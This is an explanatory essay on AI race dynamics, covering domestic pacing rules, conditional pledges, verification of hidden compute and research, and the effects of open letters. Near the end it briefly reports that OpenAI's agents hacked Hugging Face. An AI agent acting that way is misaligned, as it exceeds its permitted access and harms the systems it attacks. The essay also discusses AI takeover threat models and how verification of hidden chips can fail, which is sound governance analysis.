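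China would also get these papers. That is partly an advantage when the feared disaster is global, because Americans benefit if a Chinese laboratory keeps control of its AI. But published safety research may help the follower catch up. The project assumes that this research would advance capabilities about as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to them. It therefore suggests starting with a smaller safety share and letting auditors approve exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals how a model is built.

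### Would dropping the rules win the race?

Abiri examines the opposite policy, in which a country removes safety rules to win the race. He calls the case for this policy the Regulation Sacrifice, and argues that it holds only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

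Abiri cites a public ranking, in which users compare chatbots' answers, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. This shows that rivals can quickly match a given level of performance, but a leader that keeps improving can still stay ahead. Estimates still put the lead at around seven or eight months in 2026.

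Fast copying also weakens the case for a long pause. If rivals can match any new model within months, a lead gained by racing doesn't last, but a country that stops will also lose its lead within months. Abiri's argument therefore supports rules that cause short delays more than a long pause. A testing rule that slowed American companies by 5% would shorten their lead by about 0.6 months in a year, or a tenth of a six-month lead.

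Abiri bases the claim that rules place little burden on companies partly on environmental policy, where some economists have found that well-designed standards push companies to innovate. That evidence is relevant to tests, disclosure and liability, but it cannot support a rule meant to slow frontier AI development, because such a rule fails if it causes no delay.

Abiri argues that deregulation adds to the security dangers it is supposed to protect against. It makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term and helps more people make biological weapons later. In the long term, it leads countries to deploy AI they cannot control. If every government removes its safeguards because it fears the others, all of them become less safe, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

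Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, agrees that the race harms everyone but is much less hopeful that one country can improve matters. Dasdan uses the term "structural tragedy" for cases where several independent players are in a prisoner's dilemma, the choice that tempts them harms others, and nobody can easily enforce restraint. A computer-checked proof confirms that if such players play only once, the only equilibrium is for all of them to race. Dasdan also grades how strongly each condition applies in different fields, and the governance of major AI breakthroughs scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. Dasdan assigned those grades by judgement, and the proof does not cover them. The proof also does not show that racing is the better choice whatever others do, a point on which Abiri and Dasdan disagree.

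One of the ideas Dasdan draws on explains why companies may race when their country should not. Suppose that racing earns a company 2 and causes harm of 12, which all N companies share equally. The company races if 2 is more than 12/N, which is true when N is greater than six. With twelve companies, each bears only 1 of the 12 in harm it causes, so all twelve race, and each earns 2 but suffers a total of 12 from the racing of all twelve.

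If four of the twelve companies belong to one country and its government makes all four hold back, each gives up 2. The rule prevents harm of 48, of which each company's share is 4, so all four are better off by 2 even if the other eight keep racing. In this example, national regulation leaves the regulated companies better off without any foreign response, because it makes them act as one player. This holds only if the harms add up and the foreign companies gain nothing extra from the four companies' restraint. The result is weaker when the danger depends only on the frontier, or when the racers can take a prize from those that hold back.

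### Races to the bottom, and rules that spread

Governments use one another's leniency as a reason to regulate less. Abiri notes that the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, and that the ban's supporters warned America would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri also describes China as keeping its oversight flexible enough to maintain its speed. These examples show political pressure, but they do not show that AI companies have moved to countries with weaker rules, or that moving would have made them faster.

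Regulation in one country can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply European standards worldwide, because they want European customers and separate versions of a product are costly to maintain. A company cannot escape such a rule by moving its headquarters, because the rule applies to products sold in Europe wherever the company is based. It will comply if the profit from that market is greater than the cost of compliance, so a large market has more influence than a small one.

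A rule about sales has little effect on a model that a company uses only internally. A developer could keep its best system out of Europe and still use it to build the next one. The Brussels effect is therefore more promising for making products safer than for slowing frontier development. Abiri cites reporting on an opposing "Washington effect", in which the US government now presses its allies to regulate AI less. According to a research paper he cites, AI rules will probably remain largely fragmented, with occasional agreement between countries and some danger of a race to the bottom.

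### How a weak rule can backfire

Even without foreign competition, a badly placed rule can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. One creates a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. The other adapts it to a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. The companies share revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

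Suppose that each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety of 1 and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The table compares this with the results of two possible rules.

| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator earns | Specialist earns |
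|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 from the creator, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the rule binds only the specialist, the creator can stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the law now requires a minimum. With these numbers, a rule for the specialist lowers safety whenever the minimum is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the creator does better by continuing to invest.

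The pair of minimums in the last row makes the product safer and both companies richer. Each company wants the other to add more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, and the law solves this commitment problem.

A country that regulates only the businesses that adapt imported models may therefore lead the foreign creator to do less on safety. A rule that covers both companies produces the best result, so this is not a general argument against regulation. The model also assumes that safety increases revenue. Where safety only costs money, as it may with precautions against loss of control, companies would add less of it without a rule, so a weak rule would displace less.

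### Pacing American companies alone

The AI Futures Project wants international limits on AI but argues that the United States should not wait for them. Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A looser version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another proposal would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

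Under the first two proposals, companies could still earn money from their existing models, so the country would mainly give up part of its lead, not the whole value of its AI industry. The project suggests that the United States could relax the limits if China accelerated and speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

That safeguard works only if American officials learn of China's progress in time. If China needed a year to catch up, but officials discovered its progress three months late and American companies needed another two months to regain full speed, seven usable months would remain.

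The project also gives a reason pacing might increase the lead that matters. If China stole a new system soon after American companies finished it, the lead at that level of capability would be close to zero. Suppose instead the companies paused for six months to improve security, while a follower six months behind advanced at half speed. The companies would still be three months ahead, and their models would be harder to steal. This benefit depends on security improving faster than the follower advances.

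The project's preferred system would eventually limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the project's illustration, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful pacing might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. For three companies, the project translates this into a limit of roughly 1% risk a month each.

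Three companies at that limit reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If pacing stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a combined risk of about 60%, and keeping the combined risk at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore has to become stricter as development slows, or the extra time will increase the combined risk.

The project expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so if China does not adopt similar rules, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It would rather use most of that time late, when AI is close to outperforming experts, because haste is riskier then and AI systems can help more with safety research. The project's members disagree about whether strict limits would do good today, but they all favour trying moderate limits now so that companies and auditors know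 how to apply stricter ones later.

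## Can promises take the place of regulation?

No government can pass a law that slows a rival government, so states that want each other to hold back have to rely on promises. Companies do too, wherever the law leaves them free to race.

A developer that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to promise that it will too, whether or not it intends to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon models a state that announces what it would fight for before another state decides how much to seize. If a state loses nothing by bluffing, it makes whichever announcement would lead to the smallest seizure, regardless of what it would actually fight for. The other state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and does what it would have done without it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but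 German leaders knew that Russia had reason to bluff, and the warning had little effect.

Even a sincere promise can fail because of a commitment problem, like the one that led Hume's two farmers to lose their harvests. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to punish it.

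### How a breakthrough changes the value of a promise

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of broken bargain to large, rapid shifts in power. Its model is about war, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI race. Suppose that states A and B agree to develop AI slowly and share its benefits equally. The benefits are worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. Either state can break the agreement and race for control of all the benefits, but a race destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. The states are evenly matched in the first year, but both expect A to make a breakthrough at the end of that year, which would give A a 90% chance of winning any later race.

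| A's expected payoff | Keep the promise | Break it and race |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, with 100 at stake | 50 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 |
| After the breakthrough, with 90 at stake | 45 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 90 = 64.8 |

A has an incentive to keep its promise in the first year and break it in the second, and B can foresee this. After the breakthrough, A will accept no less than 64.8 of the remaining 90, so B can get at most 25.2. Even if A handed over all of the first year's benefits, B would get only 35.2 in total, less than the 40 it gets by racing at once. B therefore races, and each state ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it could have had.

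The agreement fails in this example if A's later chance of winning is above about 83%. If the benefits went on indefinitely and both states valued the future almost as much as the present, it would fail whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share that a race destroys. With d = 0.2, the largest rise the agreement can survive is 25 percentage points, which takes A from 50% to 75%. If a race would destroy more than a third of the benefits, no breakthrough could break an agreement between two evenly matched states, because A's chance cannot rise by more than 50 points. Promises are therefore easier to believe when racing is very destructive, provided that it would still be destructive for the side with the breakthrough. A slower shift also does less harm, since A has more time to compensate B before it gains the upper hand.

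This can happen even when both states judge each other's motives correctly. Fearon stresses that the weakening state acts early because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. He suggests that the same problem may have contributed to the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Finland refused to give up some tiny islands, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

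The rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own strength. Suppose A gave up enough computing power to keep its later chance of winning from rising above 80%. B could then count on 32.4 of the last 90, and A would need to offer it only 7.6 from the first year to match the 40 that B could get by racing. A would keep 60, compared with 40 if B raced. This supports unilateral restraint by the side that expects to win, but only if B can see that A has given up the computing power for good. If A only promised not to use it, B would have the same reason to doubt A as before.

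### What makes a promise credible

After the breakthrough, A gains 19.8 by breaking its promise. A larger penalty would deter A if B were sure to discover the breach. If B had only an even chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed 39.6. A state could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the promise, or its leaders could stake their political survival on keeping it. Fearon lists domestic political penalties of this kind among the ways to make an announcement credible.

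A developer can show that it is serious now about a promise to hold back by giving up money, for example by paying a fee to cancel a large order for chips. A developer that planned to race would not want to pay that fee. But the money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its promise next year, so it does not deter a later breach.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the penalty. Inside a country, a court can enforce a contract between two companies because neither is strong enough to defy it. Antitrust law might still rule out an agreed pause, even a verified one, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). States have no such court above them, and a breakthrough large enough to make A break its promise might also make A too strong for anyone to penalize.

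Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping its word. If B learns soon enough that A has broken its promise, verification can give B time to resume its own development before A has won. Verification does not itself punish A, so its effect depends on what B or an enforcer can then do. In December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

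Making a promise conditional on others joining also makes it safer. Anthropic, for example, has offered to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so. The post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for employees. Each signer would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each of the frontier labs signed too. A survey would first find out whether researchers would publicly sign any version of the pledge.

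In the RAND model, when the harm from haste is 1, a country that promises unconditionally to hold back gets a payoff of 3.4 if its rival races. If its pledge binds only when the rival also signs, it gets 6 if the rival signs and 5 if the rival refuses and both race, so signing leaves it no worse off than an open race. Once the pledge is in force, though, either country can raise its payoff from 6 to 6.6 by breaking it. When the harm is 3, breaking the pledge lowers a country's payoff from 6 to 4.6, so neither needs a threat of punishment to keep it.

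The condition therefore removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but any temptation to cheat remains. It also gives every party a veto. If each of five labs had a 60% chance of finding enough signers, and these chances were independent, the walkout would have about an 8% chance of happening. Dropping the reluctant labs would make the walkout more likely but less useful, and the post raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the pledge left out Chinese labs.

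### How much could inspectors check?

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because large AI projects need many of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: preventing misuse at known sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two feasible. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a known site. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

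Hidden chips are the weak point. The next table shows what would reveal a hidden site of each size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need for a large training run. It measures size in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and assumes that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Size of hidden site | What an observer could see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
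|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | About 10 months |
| 100 H100s | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | About 10 months | About 8 years |

Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody tries to disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten review proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could break the strictest limit in a month, but breaking the loosest would take about eight years even with 10,000 hidden chips. A loose limit is therefore much easier to police, but it allows far more capable models.

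A state that hid its chips could probably do better than this. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

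Limits on chips would also become less effective as researchers found ways to train the same model with less computing power. A lasting halt might therefore need limits on research, which are harder to check. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the tests that confirm an idea works in a large model, because those take much more equipment.

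People may be easier to watch than small computers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, and lists 28 ways to monitor their work or help expose a secret project. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the US has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But this advantage may not last, because AI systems could soon do most AI research, and copying a program is easier than hiring a secret team.

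Some of Scher's 28 methods are not ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same problem with controls built into chips and data centres. Those best suited to checking a treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative, while those available today would help little. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of what a data centre computes without requiring both sides to trust the same chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites an estimate that ideal tools would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones that might still work would take only months.

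Verification could therefore support a promise to avoid very large training runs sooner than a promise to stop all work on better AI. With either promise, the parties would still have to decide what happens when inspectors find a violation, a question Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

### When does a race need outside rules?

Sanctions do harm if they stop developers from taking worthwhile risks. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when this happens. They model 100 developers who meet in pairs and race for a prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but a setback may wipe out its earnings. If it skips precautions throughout, the chance of a setback is p. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something else at random.

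In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way, so the table leaves those earnings out. It sets s at 1.5 and shows average payoffs per round, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs. Two safe developers split the prize, so each gets 0.5. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one gets 1.5 × (1 − p), because it collects the prize sooner but may lose it.

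| Chance of a setback | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Both unsafe (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |

Two thresholds divide the values of p into three zones. When p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, developers are better off if they are all safe. Safe behaviour tends to spread by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78%. At this second threshold, safe and unsafe developers earn the same on average if they are equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival.

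When the risk is below 33%, which the paper calls the innovation zone, speed is worth it. At a risk of 20%, a rule that forced both developers to be safe would lower their payoffs from 0.6 to 0.5. Above 78%, in the compliance zone, developers learn to be safe without a rule. Outside rules help only in the dilemma zone between the two, where everyone would gain from safety but carelessness spreads. Copying the rival's last move doesn't solve the dilemma in a short race, because a developer that starts safely against an unsafe rival has already fallen behind by the time it can respond.

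In a very long race, what developers earn along the way matters more than the prize. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million, compared with the 4 that the market pays out each round. Safe behaviour then spreads at a risk of 60%, a level that would lead to carelessness in a short race. When the risk is low, developers may even be too cautious for their collective good, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take risks.

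The innovation zone would be smaller if the model counted everyone's welfare. It measures social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, and its main version assumes that a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. The paper finds similar results when the developers share the damage, but this still leaves out harm to the public. At a risk of 20%, each developer gains 0.1 when both are unsafe instead of safe. If a setback also harmed outsiders by more than 0.5 in the same units, the expected harm would be greater than that gain. The model is therefore a much weaker reason to leave developers alone when their failures could cause a catastrophe than when the damage stays within the company.

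### Punishing only those who break a pledge

A regulator that wanted to punish carelessness only in the dilemma zone would need to know how risky the technology was, and early in its development nobody may know. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose to let developers sort themselves. Before the race, the two can pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and a developer that refuses faces no punishment for taking risks. The population can contain five types:

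- developers that sign and keep their word, but never punish a cheat
- developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats
- cheats, who sign and then take risks
- developers that refuse to sign but are safe anyway
- developers that refuse to sign and take risks openly

The first two types take risks if their rival refuses to sign, so an open risk-taker cannot exploit them.

When the risk is low, open risk-takers dominate. In the example above with a 20% risk, they get 0.6 each, while two signers get 0.5 each, minus the small cost of signing. At a 60% risk, open risk-takers get only 0.3 against any rival who responds by taking risks too, so developers who sign and punish do better and spread. When the risk is high, most developers act safely without signing. The pledge leads to roughly the best result for developers in all three zones, and no regulator has to measure the risk. In the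 version of the model where penalties apply to all carelessness, strong penalties also suppress the useful risk-taking in the innovation zone.

The result in the dilemma zone depends on how cheating is punished, if at all. At a 60% risk, a developer matched with an honest signer gets a payoff of 0.6 by cheating unpunished and only 0.5 by being honest. Punishment in the model slows down both the cheat and the developer who inflicts it. In the paper's efficient case, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher can still win. In the inefficient case, the punisher's speed drops to 0, so the cheat wins anyway and some cheats survive in the population.

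An outside institution can punish a cheat without slowing the honest developer. The paper names the European Union and the United Nations as possible examples. A strong penalty again cuts the cheat's speed to 0.5, half that of its rival. A weaker penalty cuts it to 1, which only removes the advantage of cheating, and leads to worse safety results in the dilemma zone.

The paper suggests that developers could use legal contracts to enforce their pledges. This comes close to regulation, because a contract needs a court, a way to prove a breach and a penalty large enough to deter cheating. The main difference is that developers can refuse to sign. A pledge without sanctions works only if the game is already a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the table, that is true when the risk is above 67%, because a developer that cheats then gets less than the 0.5 it would get by keeping its word. Between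 33% and 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge alone does not change any developer's best reply.

The freedom to refuse does little harm in this model, since the developers who take the risks also suffer the setbacks. It would matter far more if one developer's failure could harm everybody. A developer that had never signed could then cause a catastrophe without breaking any promise, and the signers would add to the danger because they respond to a refusal by dropping their own precautions. Developers in the model also learn by watching which strategies succeed over many races, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended the race for everyone.

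## Can information campaigns take the place of regulation?

A developer acts on its beliefs, so people who want it to slow down can try to change those beliefs instead of changing the law. They might publish an open letter, publicly demonstrate a dangerous model or investigate a company. Such campaigns can change what rival developers believe about the danger, whether each knows that the other shares its belief, and what each knows about the other's progress.

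### Persuading both sides of the danger

With the same numbers as before, a country in the RAND model gains nothing by racing alone once it estimates the harm from haste at more than 1.6. Persuading both governments to raise their estimates from 1 to 3 would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Raising the estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 would triple the perceived harm, but racing would still be each country's best reply to whatever its rival did. Persuading only one government would not be enough either.

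In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, warning that losing control would be terrible raises its perceived harm towards the thresholds for pausing, while warning that it is likely changes those thresholds. If a campaign convinced two evenly matched states that racing carried a 30% risk of losing control instead of 15%, the threshold for a joint pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.6, but the threshold for stopping alone would rise from 8.9 to about 21.

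Anyone who warns that superintelligence may arrive soon is also saying that somebody can build it, and in this model such certainty encourages racing. Suppose a state thinks losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, and is quite unsure what it would take to build superintelligence (σ = 0.2). At that level of uncertainty, a state stops alone if this ratio is above about 2.2, so it stops. A campaign then doubles the ratio to 6 but also halves the state's uncertainty, which raises the threshold to 8.9. The state will now race if its rival does, even though it fears the technology more than before.

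Tan found that a limited disaster would not by itself slow the race, so campaigners cannot rely on an accident to change people's minds either.

### Knowing that the other side is worried

Two governments can both fear the race and still take part in it. In the RAND stag hunt with a cost of 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 53% likely to do so. Suppose both governments are worried, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other is. If an unworried rival would race whatever happens, each puts the chance of restraint at no more than 50%. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 3 each, instead of the 6 each would get if both held back.

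Telling each government the truth in private might not solve this. If Washington learned that Beijing was worried but thought Beijing still doubted that Washington was, it would still expect Beijing to race. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement can create common knowledge because each reader can see that the others have read it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

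But a government that isn't worried about advanced AI has a reason to pretend it is, just as it has a reason to make false promises, because it gains if its rival holds back. A warning is more convincing if the speaker stands to lose something by giving it, or if both sides can check the evidence themselves. Employees who say that their own industry might lose control of its products probably risk more than executives who call for new rules. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

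In a stag hunt, racing remains an equilibrium even when both sides sincerely agree about the danger, because each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

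A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, when teams do not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win by choosing a level just below 0.5. It would then get almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lost. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level until the follower gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The follower would then get 0.3 whether it overtook or not, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is dangerous and a lead greater than e removes the danger.

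The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and shows the average chance of disaster before anyone knows how skilled the teams will be.

| Enmity and range of skill | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
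| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has no special reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If each also knows its rival's skill, even two very skilled teams cut corners when they are closely matched, so learning a rival's skill nearly triples the danger when enmity (e) is 1 and the range of skill (μ) is 4. With less enmity and a narrow range of skill, full openness is safer than private knowledge, with the danger at 42% rather than 56%.

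The number of teams also matters. If every team has full information, with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. A state's chance of winning is

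1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. The earlier model corresponds to an infinite m.

This changes the conclusion about openness. In the main numerical example, with strong enmity, letting both states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because luck decides so much that a state gains little by cutting corners, and a state that knows it is far behind can stop trying to catch up. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, remain at least as safe as states that know only their own. The danger also rises if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

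Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with events from 1957. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials already believed they were far behind, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition by showing the Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race. The United States gave its own programme new priority and put up a satellite four months later. These cases are illustrations and cannot test the theory, and nobody has measured m for AI.

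In both of these models each side chooses once, so openness lets a team see how close its rival is but not reward restraint or respond to a breach. Later models let the sides respond to each other. In one of these, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, transparency makes pacing easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, conjectures that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but its model does not include such uncertainty.

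### What followed the open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which warned that labs were under pressure to cut corners on safety. The pause did not happen, and that July one of the signers, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company, xAI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This public agreement about the danger did not change anyone's best reply, and the three companies went on developing more capable models.

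In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the US government. The next month, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to study AI safety. These measures gave officials more information, but none limited the speed of development. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

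The timing fits with the letters having influenced governments, but does not prove that they did. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and both were startling enough that they could have prompted the letters and the policies independently of each other.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. No country with a frontier developer has adopted such a ban.

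*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, asked only that governments prepare the tools for a slowdown, so people could sign it even if they did not think the time for one had come. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,386 by September. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it was "softpedaling" the risk of destroying civilisation.

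The signers' comments show the limits of persuasion. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signers already believe the warning and work at the companies concerned, yet they still expect the race to continue unless there is a common mechanism to restrain it.

Within about a week of the statement, the AI Futures Project had drafted proposals for domestic rules that cite it in their opening line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Dario Amodei called for pacing in September and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were begging for regulation, but the headline of TechRadar's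 *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that nobody seemed willing to slow down.

The AI Futures Project says its proposals respond to the statement, so the statement probably helped to shape them. Its effect on the executives is harder to isolate because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only days earlier, and thezvi writes that the hack made the need for preparation more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful about the future, largely because of the statement and partly because of other evidence from the previous two months.

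### Does rising concern make a moratorium more likely?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, infers from the letters, opinion polls and government measures that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. In its model, greater perceived harm makes a pause more attractive, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement.

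The polls do not establish that concern has risen. In 2023, a YouGov poll found 43% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, while about 60% supported the six-month pause. In May of that year, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Because each poll asked a different question, the difference between 61% and 64% is not evidence of a trend. The paper also presents the Reuters/Ipsos poll as support for the 2025 result, although it came more than two years earlier. All of these polls were taken after the first letter, so they cannot measure its effect.

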